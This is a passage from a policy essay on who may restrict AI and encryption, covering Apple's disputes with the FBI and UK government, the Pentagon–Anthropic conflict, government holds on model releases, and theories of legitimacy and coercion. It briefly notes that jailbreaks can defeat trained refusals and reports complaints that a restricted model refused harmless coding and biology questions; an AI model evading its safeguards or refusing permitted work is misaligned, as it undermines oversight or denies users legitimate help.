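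The Clipper chip failed because few people wanted to buy it. AT&T was the only company to make a full product based on it, and each device cost over $1,000 when software could increasingly do the same job for almost nothing. Blaze thinks escrow would have failed even with a sturdier design. He is probably right, since a longer checksum would have stopped his attack but wouldn't have given anyone a reason to buy the chip.

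Foreign competition probably did the most to end the export controls. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that the government dropped key escrow mainly because industry warned that the policy would hold back American technology companies abroad. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, so foreigners who couldn't buy strong encryption from an American company had many alternatives. Bernstein's lawsuit added pressure and may have affected the timing, since the White House announced the change four months after he won in May. But officials could have answered the lawsuit with a narrow exception for source code, and they went much further.

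Encryption hindered wiretapping less than feared, at least for the first decade. Blaze notes that police encountered encryption in only six of 3,194 wiretaps in 2010, and that it never kept them from the evidence. Those figures exclude locked phones, which were the FBI's problem in 2016.

### Apple and the FBI, 2016

In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone that one of them, Syed Farook, had used for his job with the county. Apple gave investigators older backups from its servers, but the phone itself had a passcode and might erase its data after ten wrong guesses.

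On February 16, 2016, a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to help. She relied on the All Writs Act, a law from 1789 that lets courts issue the orders they need to do their work. Apple was to supply software that would:

- disable the automatic erasing
- let the FBI enter guesses electronically instead of by hand
- remove the phone's delays between guesses

The order limited the software to Farook's phone and allowed Apple to keep it on its own premises. Apple could still object that the work was an unreasonable burden.

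Apple chief executive Tim Cook published a letter to customers the same day, calling the software "too dangerous to create". He argued that someone could adapt it to other phones, and that courts could use the same reasoning to make companies build other surveillance tools. FBI director James Comey said the bureau wasn't trying to set a precedent. But Manhattan's district attorney said he had 175 locked iPhones waiting, so Cook was right that more requests would follow.

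Two weeks later a magistrate judge in New York, James Orenstein, refused a similar request in a drug case. That phone ran older software, so Apple could have extracted the data without writing new code. Orenstein still held that the All Writs Act didn't allow the order, because Congress had considered whether to make companies like Apple help and had chosen not to. His ruling didn't bind the court in California.

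The California court never had to decide whether he was right. The day before a hearing in March, the government said that an outside party had shown it another possible way into Farook's phone. A week later it reported success and dropped the case. It also abandoned its appeal in New York after somebody supplied the passcode.

Prosecutors had told the California court that only Apple could provide the help they needed. In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general found that this was accurate as far as the FBI knew, but that the bureau hadn't searched thoroughly for alternatives. The unit responsible for locked phones consulted the FBI's remote hacking unit only days before the court application. That unit's head knew a vendor that was about 90 percent of the way to a solution.

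The inspector general mostly blamed poor communication. But a senior FBI official had suspected that the head of the phone unit didn't want to find a solution because he hoped for a court ruling against Apple. The unit head was reportedly unhappy when the vendor's success ended the case. If some officials did want a precedent, going to court before checking the alternatives was a poor way to get one.

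The dispute produced no statute either, although two senators drafted a bill to make companies decrypt data under a court order. So it remained unsettled whether the government can force a technology company to build something it objects to. A version of that question came up again when the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic.

Meanwhile, Apple kept changing the iPhone. A 2018 update cut off data through the charging port once a phone had been locked for an hour, which blocked some of the tools police were using.

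### Apple and the United Kingdom, from 2025

British ministers already had the kind of statute the FBI lacked. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can give a company a "technical capability notice", which requires it to maintain the ability to help with warrants. That help can include removing encryption that the company itself applied. A notice doesn't authorise any surveillance on its own, as Keenan and Basri (2026) explain in *The Ticker Tape*. The company can ask for a review and then appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears surveillance cases. But the company may not reveal that the notice exists without the Home Secretary's permission.

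On February 7, 2025, the Washington Post reported that Apple had received such a notice in January. The dispute centred on Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the keys for most iCloud data only on the user's devices, so Apple can't read that data even if it receives a warrant. The notice reportedly demanded access to users' data worldwide. Computer Weekly later reported that it covered everything users store on iCloud, citing a tribunal document based on "assumed facts".

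Apple withdrew the setting from the UK instead of building a way around it (EFF, 2025). The withdrawal could not satisfy a demand for data from other countries, and Apple challenged the notice at the tribunal.

In *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, the Home Secretary wanted even the existence of the hearing kept secret. The judges refused, calling this "a truly extraordinary step". In April 2025, they also rejected her request to conceal the parties' names and the subject of the case, though they didn't say whether the press reports were true (Singh and Johnson, 2025).

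By then, American officials were objecting in public. President Trump compared the demand to "something that you hear about with China". In July, British officials told the Financial Times that the Home Office would have to back down because the US vice-president was so annoyed. In August, Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a back door to Americans' data.

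According to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, the government reportedly withdrew the first notice and issued a second, aimed at British users. The Financial Times reported the new order on October 1, 2025, and quoted British sources who said Washington had stopped pressing. US pressure had helped Apple a good deal, but Gabbard had spoken only of protecting Americans, and British users ended up little better off.

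The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because of a "change of circumstances", and Apple brought another in July 2026. The government still refused to confirm or deny that any notice existed. The information regulator, the ICO, had allowed it to give that answer to a freedom of information request in February 2026 (*Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026).

The tribunal was less accommodating, and on November 19, 2026, it confirmed that the Home Secretary had given Apple a notice (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). British courts normally accept the government's assessment of a security risk unless it is irrational, but these judges examined the evidence. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), they inferred that the government had authorised officials to brief the newspapers, so confirming the notice would tell hostile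 actors little they didn't know. The Home Office said it had investigated the reports and identified no government source, but gave no details. It also produced no assessment that the disclosures of April 2025 had done any harm, as Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) notes.

Keenan and Basri call this the first time a court has publicly confirmed such a notice against the government's wishes. But its contents remain secret, and the tribunal hasn't decided whether the notice is lawful. The full hearing should take place in the first half of 2027. New British users still can't turn on Advanced Data Protection. Existing users will eventually have to turn it off, though Apple had set no deadline when the tribunal ruled.

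The dispute has so far produced a ruling on secrecy but none on encryption. It also exposes a weakness in some rules written in advance, which is that governments can apply them in secret. The Investigatory Powers Act is public and general, but the public learned how ministers were applying it to Apple only because somebody leaked the notice.

### Technical and contractual limits as bargaining power

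After the November ruling, a British government spokesperson said that decisions about public safety must not be made "in the boardrooms of technology companies" (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). The Pentagon had said much the same about Anthropic. But Apple was better placed than Anthropic to resist, because of what happens if the company and the government don't agree.

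If Apple and a government can't agree on access to data protected by Advanced Data Protection, the data stays unreadable. Apple can wait, while the government has to find another way in or get the product changed. When Anthropic and the Pentagon couldn't agree, the Pentagon already had a working copy of Claude Gov, and little more than a contract limited how the Pentagon could use it.

| What enforces the limit | Position if talks fail | What the government can try next |
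|---|---|---|
| Encryption, with keys only on users' devices | The company can't read the data | Find a security flaw, or order a redesign |
| Filters on the lab's own servers | The lab can go on blocking the use | Demand different filters, or change supplier |
| Refusals trained into a delivered model | The model goes on refusing, though not reliably | Work around the refusals, or demand a retrained model |
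| Contract terms alone | The customer can go ahead | Nothing more is needed unless the lab sues |

A company that can't comply with a warrant also has an easier time politically than one that can but refuses. Apple was more exposed in San Bernardino because it could have written the software and had to defend its refusal. OpenAI is in a similar position with the Pentagon, since it can't claim that changing its own filters is impossible.

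Labs can't fully copy what Apple did. Encryption keeps out everyone who lacks the key, whatever their reason for wanting the data, but Anthropic's limit on surveillance depends on the purpose. An analyst could give a model almost the same instructions for sorting location records from a foreign battlefield as for records from an American city, and the model might not be able to distinguish the two. Jailbreaks can also defeat trained refusals, whereas nobody can realistically guess a modern encryption key.

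A lab that relies on a contract can still threaten to withhold its next model, but that threat was weak against the Pentagon, which had other suppliers. A lab has more bargaining power before it delivers a model than afterwards, so it should settle the wording of any limit it cares about, and any technical checks, before handing the model over.

Governments can still get around a company's technical limits or pressure the company to remove them. The FBI got into Farook's phone without Apple's help, and Britain's demand led Apple to withdraw an encryption feature from the entire country. But removing a feature visibly affects many ordinary users, who may complain, while a change to the terms of a military contract affects hardly anyone who would notice it.

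In disputes over release limits, a lab's technical control over its model weakens its position. Anthropic was able to shut off Fable 5, so it couldn't argue that complying with the Commerce Department's order was impossible. The developer of an open model could make that argument once people had downloaded the model.

Foreign competition may weaken export controls on AI models as it weakened those on encryption. According to Anthropic, a Chinese model could already find the vulnerabilities that led to Fable 5's suspension. But fewer countries can supply a substitute for a frontier model, because training one takes an enormous amount of computing power, whereas a good programmer can write encryption software from a published description. Controls on the most capable models could therefore remain effective for as long as American labs stay ahead.

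## Does a limit set by public dispute have legitimate authority?

Having the power to impose a limit doesn't give anyone the right to do so. This applies to Apple, which could keep its customers' data unreadable whatever British ministers wanted, and to the Commerce Department, which could force Fable 5 off the market within hours. A limit has legitimate authority if the people it affects have good reason to accept it, even when they would have chosen differently. Political theorists mostly look for that reason in democratic authorisation, fair procedure or good results.

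The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, in *Governing in Europe* (1999), distinguished two kinds of legitimacy. A rule has "input" legitimacy if it comes from people whom voters chose and can remove, and "output" legitimacy if it solves a problem that citizens share. Results are a weak basis for authority when people disagree about what a good result is. Nearly everyone wants to keep hacking tools from criminals, but Americans disagree about how much the government should watch the public.

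In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagined a king who fails to make law in eight ways, including deciding every case separately, keeping his rules secret, demanding the impossible, and enforcing something other than what he announced. Fuller thought that a ruler who failed completely in any one of these ways hadn't made law. The White House's release restrictions had several of these procedural faults to some degree. The August framework was unpublished, and the June directive required Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals even though it couldn't reliably identify them.

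The psychologist Tom Tyler studied what makes people accept authority in practice. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents about their dealings with the police and courts, and interviewed about half of them again a year later. Their view of the authorities depended more on whether they thought officials had treated them fairly than on whether they had won. Fair treatment included having a chance to state their case. Tyler studied individuals rather than companies, and people can accept an authority that doesn't deserve it. Still, his findings suggest that the Pentagon made its authority harder to accept by excluding Anthropic before hearing its side.

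### Should elected officials decide all lawful uses?

The administration and its supporters appeal to democratic authorisation. Trump accused Anthropic of forcing the military to obey its "Terms of Service instead of our Constitution" (quoted in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner*, 2026). Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), argues that a company can't expect to benefit from being embedded in military systems while keeping a "private veto over lawful operations". His colleague O'Neill adds in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* (2026) that a company which markets itself as indispensable to the country's future can't then decide when the country may use its technology to defend itself.

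This argument has force, since voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon but not Dario Amodei. Its main weakness is that it relies on the word "lawful". Congress has set few rules for military AI, so the officials who want to use a model also largely decide which uses are legal. Amos Toh told Hendrix that he doubted the disputed uses were lawful. Large-scale analysis of Americans' data may conflict with the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches, and autonomous weapons may be unable to tell civilians from soldiers as the law of war requires.

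AFPI could reply that courts and Congress can correct an administration that reads the law too generously, while nobody outside a company can correct its usage policy. But courts and Congress can act only if they know what the administration is doing. Elections are also a poor check on a secret programme, as the warrantless surveillance after September 11 showed.

Authority over the military also doesn't automatically extend to its suppliers. A government needs a law to make a company produce something. The Defense Production Act may be such a law, but Hegseth only threatened to use it. Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business, so he and Anthropic are closer than the rhetoric about vetoes suggests. They disagree about whether a company that does sell to the military may attach conditions.

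### May a company refuse, and say so?

A Tech Policy Press article urging Congress to step in describes the dispute as a disagreement over procurement. The military decides what it wants to buy, companies decide what they will sell and on what terms, and neither is wrong to take a position. If they can't agree, the military can go to another supplier.

A company may also know better than its customer how its product fails. At a hearing in July, the government's lawyers argued that the Pentagon can't evaluate an AI model as it would hardware, calling the nature of such models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The difficulty of evaluating a model may be a reason to distrust its supplier, but it is also a reason not to let the model fire weapons without human approval.

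The most serious objection to this position is that a usage policy is itself a private rule, made without the consent of the people it affects. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, applies this objection to the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude. Publishing it makes the company's intentions transparent but doesn't make the company accountable to the public. Abiri also thinks a thorough corporate document can do harm by appearing to settle questions that should stay open to public debate.

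In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans, chosen to be representative, to contribute principles for an AI model. Their list overlapped with Anthropic's own by roughly half. A model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine measures and performed as well on language and reasoning tasks. Abiri complains that Anthropic's 2026 constitution doesn't mention this experiment. The experiment shows that consultation is practical and changes the result, but 1,000 volunteers have no more authority than a company to bind everyone else.

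Using different rules for military customers strengthens the objection. The constitution tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. Anthropic has said only that military models may be trained differently, but Abiri concludes that the constitution doesn't govern them at all. Military customers may well need different rules, but the problem is that Anthropic hasn't published those rules in full. The public learned of the company's two remaining limits because of the dispute over them.

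In Anthropic's defence, refusing to take part is different from governing other people. Its two limits bound only customers who had agreed to them, and the Pentagon replaced Claude within about seven months. This defence is strongest when the refusal has little effect. If every capable lab refused the same use, or only one lab could supply the model, a private decision would in practice determine what the military could do. The company would then need much better grounds than its own judgment.

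### Should the decision belong to the legislature?

Toh wants Congress to set substantive rules on how much human judgment the use of force requires. Kat Duffy wants Congress to protect Americans' personal information, which would cover purchased data no matter which model the government used. Abiri praises Anthropic for resisting more forcefully than any other major AI company, but objects that the use of AI to choose bombing targets shouldn't depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO".

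A statute would have the best claim to democratic authority, and it would usually satisfy Fuller's requirements better than a contract or a social media post. But Congress has mostly failed to act, and Duffy told Hendrix that she didn't know what it would take to get the parties to agree. Until they do, deferring to Congress leaves the decision with whoever controls the model, which for Claude Gov was the Pentagon.

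Toh argues that Congress can do a good deal without passing a comprehensive law. In its inquiries into military action in Venezuela and Iran, for example, it could ask how the Pentagon used AI and with what safeguards. That would improve oversight, but it wouldn't settle what a lab may refuse in the meantime.

Congress seems to have the best claim to set general limits on military AI. Until it does, the Pentagon may choose another supplier and a lab may decline to sell. Any limit they agree on has the authority of a contract and doesn't bind other labs or customers. A statute that permitted some use of AI wouldn't oblige Anthropic to help with it unless Congress also required that help and the courts allowed the requirement.

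### When does an official request become coercion?

The question of authority is complicated for release limits because the White House said that companies were making the decisions. The test American courts use to decide whether compliance with an official's request is really voluntary began with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had created a commission to look for publications that might corrupt the young. A book distributor stopped selling titles the commission considered objectionable after it sent him lists of them, reminded him of its duty to recommend prosecutions, and told him that the police had the lists too.

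The commission said it was only giving advice. The Court accepted that the distributor was legally "free" to ignore the notices, but held that his compliance wasn't voluntary. It observed that people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats" (reprinted in *American Constitutionalism*, Oxford University Press).

The U.S. Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same principle to a financial regulator. The NRA alleged that Maria Vullo, who oversaw insurers in New York, told Lloyd's executives about violations in their market and offered to overlook those unrelated to the NRA if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's agreed. The Court held unanimously that this conduct, if it occurred, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise an organisation and try to persuade others to shun it, but they may not use state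 power to punish or suppress its speech.

Courts consider four things in deciding whether a request was coercive:

- the official's choice of words and tone
- whether the official has regulatory authority over the recipient
- whether the recipient took the request as a threat
- whether the official mentioned any adverse consequences

No single factor decides the matter. A threat can be implicit, and an offer of leniency can be as coercive as a threat of prosecution.

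The June request to OpenAI is hard to judge by this test. Axios described it as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The two White House offices that made the request couldn't punish OpenAI directly. But Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who discussed the model with Sam Altman, ran the department that had just restricted Anthropic's models. OpenAI complied despite its objections.

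On the other side, nobody has reported that an official threatened OpenAI or offered it anything. A source told Axios that the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic shut off its models. The White House also pointed to the executive order's ban on mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), but that ban hadn't prevented the export controls on Anthropic. If Lutnick had told OpenAI that GPT-5.6 would face the same controls without a delay, the request would look clearly coercive. On the public evidence, OpenAI was under pressure, but a court might well want more proof of a threat.

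OpenAI would also have to show that officials were trying to punish or suppress speech. The officials' stated concern was the model's hacking ability, and courts haven't settled how far the First Amendment protects the release of a model. A company would have an easier case if officials pressured it over a chatbot's political opinions. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* (2025) reported that two First Amendment experts cited *Vullo* in AI companies' favour when state officials pressured them in 2025 over what their chatbots said about Trump.

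Even a good legal claim may achieve little. The NRA won at the Supreme Court, but the Second Circuit dismissed its suit in 2025, according to the Wikipedia article on *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. The appeals court held that Vullo was immune because the law hadn't been clear enough when she acted. A lab that needs officials' goodwill for its next release also has little reason to sue them.

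### What do the public and outside groups think?

Four online surveys suggest that Americans would let companies restrict military uses but want the government to oversee releases. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), commissioned by a technology think tank, and Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) covered military limits. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), from an advocacy group, and Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) covered releases and safety disputes.

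| Survey | Sample | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF | 1,976 adults, February 25 | AI companies may restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, or must give the military full access | May restrict 53%, full access 29% |
| Change Research | 1,541 registered voters, March 8–12 | If a company objects to certain military uses: the company decides, the two sides compromise, or the military may use any important US technology anyway | Company 42%, compromise 23%, military 17% |
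| AIPI | 1,007 likely voters, June 10–11 | Government safety review before release should be required or voluntary | Required 65%, voluntary 22%, not sure 14% |
| Verasight | 1,690 adults, June 18–19 | In safety disputes, the government or the AI companies should generally have the final say | Government 49%, companies 15%, not sure 35% |

The pattern may arise because people support whichever side wants the tighter limit, but different people answered different questions, and the wording probably mattered. Verasight also found that 81 percent would let the government block a system "if it is found to pose a risk". Few people would oppose that, and the question left out who makes the finding, the point on which Anthropic and the government disagreed.

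Americans were much more divided by party over the military dispute than over who should have the final say about safety. When Change Research described the positions of Anthropic and Hegseth, 78 percent of Democrats sided with the company and 62 percent of Republicans with Hegseth. In Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans said the government should have the final say.

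Support for the limits themselves also depends on how pollsters describe them. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 randomly selected adults, found 51 percent against the military using AI to select targets and 36 percent in favour. But respondents narrowly favoured military AI surveillance "for security purposes", 45 percent to 44, in a question that didn't mention Americans as the targets.

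Many people had no settled view. In the ITIF survey, 56 percent had heard little or nothing about the Pentagon dispute. The body people trusted most with decisions about AI was an independent scientific or ethics board, at only 22 percent. None of the four questions in the table offered Congress as an answer, but voters who told Change Research they wanted "something else" often asked for congressional oversight.

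The groups that filed court briefs for Anthropic were politically diverse. The civil liberties organisations FIRE and EFF filed their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) jointly with the libertarian Cato Institute, the technology group Chamber of Progress and an association of First Amendment lawyers. The foundation behind Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Watchdog Group Files Brief Slamming Federal Actions Against Anthropic* (2026) also supported the company. AFPI says it filed the only brief in Washington that supported the government.

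This support was mainly for a company's right not to be punished, a narrower question than who should set military limits. TechNet and three other trade associations complained that the Pentagon had turned a dispute over commercial terms into a security finding that disrupted the whole industry. They also had a business interest, since many of their members sell to the government and use Claude.

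### What does publicity add, and what does it cost?

Both sides had to explain themselves because the conflict was public. Amodei's statement drew attention to the government's purchases of personal data, and Axios noted that the argument over model releases was happening "in public, in real time", with Trump's former AI czar among the critics. Anthropic's lawsuit forced the government to produce the record behind its sanctions, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called that record "slim".

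The public saw much less of the resulting limits than of the dispute. As the February deadline passed, Duffy pointed out that everyone was discussing a contract that "no one's seen". Rosen objects that OpenAI negotiated its safeguards in a hurry, behind closed doors and without congressional oversight. She also warns that the public dispute showed foreign rivals in unusual detail where American policy on military AI was unsettled.

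A disclosure rule could make some of this openness routine. FIRE has proposed a law that would require federal officials to disclose their communications with online services, including chatbots, about moderating content. A similar rule for requests about model releases, with exceptions for security details, would have required officials to disclose what they asked of OpenAI.

A government can also punish a lab for speaking publicly, as Judge Lin found in Anthropic's case. The D.C. Circuit disagreed about the motive, but another lab could still decide it is safer to object in private.

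Publicity may also help explain why the Pentagon punished Anthropic but accepted similar-looking limits from OpenAI. The Pentagon could cite the difference in contract wording, but without a published standard or the full contracts, outsiders can't tell how much that difference mattered compared with Anthropic's decision to argue in public.

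## Is public dispute faster than writing a standard?

The Commerce Department took Fable 5 off the market within hours, and regulations usually take years to write. But the department's letter restricted one company for 18 days, whereas a regulation binds a whole industry until somebody changes it. A fair comparison needs two measurements:

- **Time to effect** runs from the first demand until a limit binds somebody in practice.
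- **Time to a settled rule** runs from the first demand until there is a general rule that courts or legislatures have settled.

Both times in the table run from the earliest demand with a known date, whether it came from a government, a company or protesters. Time to effect ends when someone first had to comply or, in disputes about loosening a limit, when the old limit was first loosened. Time to a settled rule ends when a legislature passed the rule or an agency adopted it. If someone challenged an agency's rule in court, it ends at the ruling.

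| Case | First demand | Time to effect | Time to a settled rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military use of Claude | Hegseth's memo, January 9, 2026 | 49 days (sanctions, February 27) | None; litigation open after ten months |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce letter, June 12, 2026 | Same day; lifted after 18 days | None |
| GPT-5.6 | Request reported June 25, 2026 | 1 day (restricted preview); general release after 14 days | None |
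| White House reviews | Executive order, June 2, 2026 | 62 days (framework complete, but voluntary) | None |
| Thalidomide | Merrell's application, September 1960 | Under 60 days (Kelsey's first refusal) | 2 years 1 month (1962 amendments) |
| AIDS drugs | Protest, October 11, 1988 | 8 days (interim rule) | 4 years 2 months (accelerated approval) |
| Outside telephone equipment | Hush-A-Phone complaint, 1948 | 8 years (1956 ruling) | 29 years (court upheld registration, 1977) |
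| Wiretap access | FBI proposal, 1992 | 5 years (industry standard, 1997) | 2 years (1994 act) |
| Encryption exports | Clipper proposal, April 1993 | None; hardly anyone bought the chip | 6 years 9 months (January 2000 rules) |
| Apple's UK encryption | Secret notice, January 2025 | Under 2 months (Apple withdrew the feature) | None; full hearing due in 2027 |
| *Baseline:* federal rulemaking | Varies by study | About 1 to 4 years | The same, unless somebody sues |
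| *Baseline:* EU AI Act | Proposal, April 21, 2021 | 4 years 3 months (duties on general-purpose models) | 3 years 3 months (entry into force) |

Some of the starting dates are debatable. The Pentagon asked Anthropic in the autumn of 2025 to drop its limits, and counting from then would roughly double or triple the 49 days. The White House probably approached OpenAI some time before Axios reported the request. Officials also asked Anthropic to pause Fable 5 before they sent the Commerce letter, but the date of that request isn't public.

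The 62-day count for the White House reviews ends on August 3, when an official confirmed that the framework was final. But the bargaining had started before the order. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), some industry officials had pushed to cut the government access period in the May draft from 90 days to 14.

### How long rules normally take

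Estimates of how long federal rulemaking takes depend on which rules the researchers counted. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that 16 rules took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. In *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*, Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants faster regulation, analysed more than 20 years of data on economically significant rules. They took 2.4 years on average, but those finished in 2016 took 3.8.

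Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* reports a median of only 13 months per rule and argues that long delays are a problem at particular agencies. The median is a little over a year at the agency that runs Medicare, while the Environmental Protection Agency's air office typically takes two and a half years. The workplace safety agency finished only four rules in the period studied, and they took a decade on average, partly because the agency expects industry to fight its rules. Industry might also fight a binding rule on frontier models, though Anthropic, at least, has asked for one.

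The European Union's AI Act took a little over three years from proposal to entry into force. Article 113 of the act delayed the duties on general-purpose models for another year, until August 2, 2025. ChatGPT appeared about halfway through the negotiations, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models that the original proposal lacked.

Public disputes are clearly faster than writing a standard at restricting a particular company. They don't seem to be faster at producing general rules. The older disputes in the table that produced a general rule took two to 29 years, and none of the 2026 disputes has produced one yet. The table covers only a few well-known cases, and some may be well known because they were unusually hard to settle.

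Publicity can help a bill pass faster once it is written. Congress passed the 1962 drug amendments 87 days after the Washington Post put Frances Kelsey on its front page, but Senator Kefauver had already written the bill. Courts are harder to hurry. The D.C. Circuit expedited Anthropic's case and still took 200 days from petition to judgment.

### What a delay means when models improve quickly

A delay of a few weeks matters more in AI than it did for telephones. Less than three months after Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to its partners, OpenAI's Sol rivalled it on a hacking benchmark.

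This is only one benchmark, and OpenAI ran the tests. But if a rival needs about three months to match the best model, the 18-day suspension of Fable 5 used up roughly a fifth of Anthropic's lead. A four-year rulemaking would span about 16 of these three-month periods. A rule written to cover the models that were dangerous when the rulemaking began would probably cover many ordinary models by the time it finished.

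### The case for threats

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a technology is easiest to control when it is new, but nobody knows yet what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

In *Agency Threats* (2011), the law professor Tim Wu proposed a way for regulators to act early without committing themselves. An agency threat is an official warning that changes a company's conduct without a binding rule. It can be a letter, a speech or a private meeting that signals the agency may act.

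Wu thinks an agency facing a new technology has two bad alternatives to making a threat. It can write a rule before it understands the facts, but the rule will probably last a long time and may be tied up in court. Or it can do nothing and let the industry settle its habits without public input. A threat works quickly, and the agency can usually retract it if it proves unnecessary. Wu considers threats much harder to justify in a mature industry because the facts are clearer.

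One of Wu's examples is a 2004 speech in which FCC chairman Michael Powell told broadband companies to respect four "Internet Freedoms", including customers' freedom to use the applications they chose. The FCC later investigated Madison River, a small telephone company accused of blocking internet calls. In less than a month, the company promised to comply and paid $15,000.

### The replies to Wu

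Brito (2014), in *“Agency Threats” and the Rule of Law*, compares this method to a protection racket, in which one burnt shop is enough to persuade the other shopkeepers. The article makes several objections:

- **Agencies have other options.** They can investigate, hold workshops, or start writing a rule and abandon it if they find no problem. The law also allows emergency rulemaking.
- **Uncertainty affects threats too.** Officials who know too little to write a good rule may also know too little to make a good threat. If threats are cheaper mistakes but officials make more of them, the public may gain nothing.
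- **Threats escape review.** Companies that sued over warning letters from the FDA found the agency arguing that the dispute wasn't ready for a court.
- **Officials may not back down.** Wu gives no evidence that agencies readily retract threats, and they have reputations to protect.

The disputes over model releases offer some evidence on the last point. Officials lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 within three weeks, which supports Wu's view. But in both cases they could point to something the company had done. Anthropic had made new commitments, and Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after talking with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Officials might find it harder to withdraw a threat that had achieved nothing. The Fable 5 case is also an imperfect test because the Commerce letter was a binding order.

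Brito's advice to investigate first would have helped with Fable 5, since most of the evidence that the jailbreak was minor came after the shutdown. Waiting for that evidence would have been dangerous if the jailbreak had been serious, but officials could have started by pausing only the affected capability.

*Regulating Disruptive Innovation* (Cortez, 2014) warns that threats can also become outdated. In the late 1980s the FDA dealt with computerised medical devices mainly through informal guidance, which became a weak default and outlasted the technology it was meant for. Cortez argues that it usually takes a tragedy or other shock to break such inertia. He would use threats only as a short first step towards binding law, and praises the FCC for moving from threats to rules on internet access.

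The FCC's record is less encouraging than Cortez suggests. It adopted the binding rules only in 2010, six years after Powell's speech, and the D.C. Circuit struck down most of them in January 2014. The threat changed Madison River's conduct in under a month, but it left other companies unsure of their obligations for about a decade.

Wu's argument suits release limits better than limits on military use. In June nobody outside OpenAI knew exactly how dangerous GPT-5.6's hacking skills were, and a few weeks of tests could help answer that. Tests could also show whether Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons. But Anthropic and the Pentagon mainly disagreed about who should decide such questions and what the government may do with Americans' data, and better information wouldn't settle either dispute.

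The administration moved toward what Cortez recommends when it turned its requests into a framework within about two months. But it made the framework voluntary and didn't publish it, so in practice a company still has to ask officials about each model.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that officials who rush to govern new technology may give up the law's durability and generality. The June restrictions had neither, since they applied to particular companies' models and ended within weeks.

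### What reversals cost

Reversing a limit quickly makes mistakes less harmful, but it doesn't necessarily undo the limit's effects. The Commerce order interrupted a product that Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". When Fable 5 returned, its stricter filter sent harmless coding requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, more often. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services waited longer to get it back.

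*Fable's Return and Fallout* describes complaints that Fable 5 had become worse at coding and refused basic questions about biology. The biology complaints may have had little to do with the government, because the model had blocked some questions about biological research since its launch.

Most people could switch to another model for a few weeks, but this was harder for businesses that had built their work around the new one. Theo Browne, who runs the chatbot platform T3 Chat, had started using GPT-5.6 to operate his computer and joked that he "quickly started to go insane" after losing access. A business that loses a model it relies on has to adapt its software to a replacement, test it, and then decide whether to switch back.

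The Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude, and the change will be difficult to reverse. Even if Anthropic wins its rehearing, Pentagon staff will already have moved to other models, and no court has said the Pentagon must buy Claude again.

Contractors had to follow a rule that kept changing. Within 40 days of Hegseth's post, the Pentagon had narrowed his ban, one court had blocked part of the sanctions, and another had left the rest in force. A cautious contractor might well have dropped Claude at the first announcement and not gone back to it, whatever the courts later decided.

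Some companies may also prepare for restrictions that never return. Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need a way to check users' nationality. A company that built such a system in June would have had no immediate use for it in July, but it couldn't rule out another government order.

Investors face the same uncertainty. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky told Axios that the government's role would cause "re-rating pressure", meaning investors may value labs less if officials can delay their best products. A delay of unknown length is harder to price than a known delay of two weeks, which would probably have little effect on a lab's value.

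OpenAI's customers had a better idea than Anthropic's of how long they would have to wait. Altman had told staff that he hoped to release GPT-5.6 widely a "couple of weeks later", and he did. In Anthropic's case, officials gave different accounts of what would end the restrictions. A published maximum length for these holds would let customers decide whether to wait or switch.

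## Who can capture the process?

A lab may need to persuade only a few officials to lift a release limit, and the public may never learn what the two sides agreed. Limits made this way seem especially vulnerable to capture by the companies they regulate.

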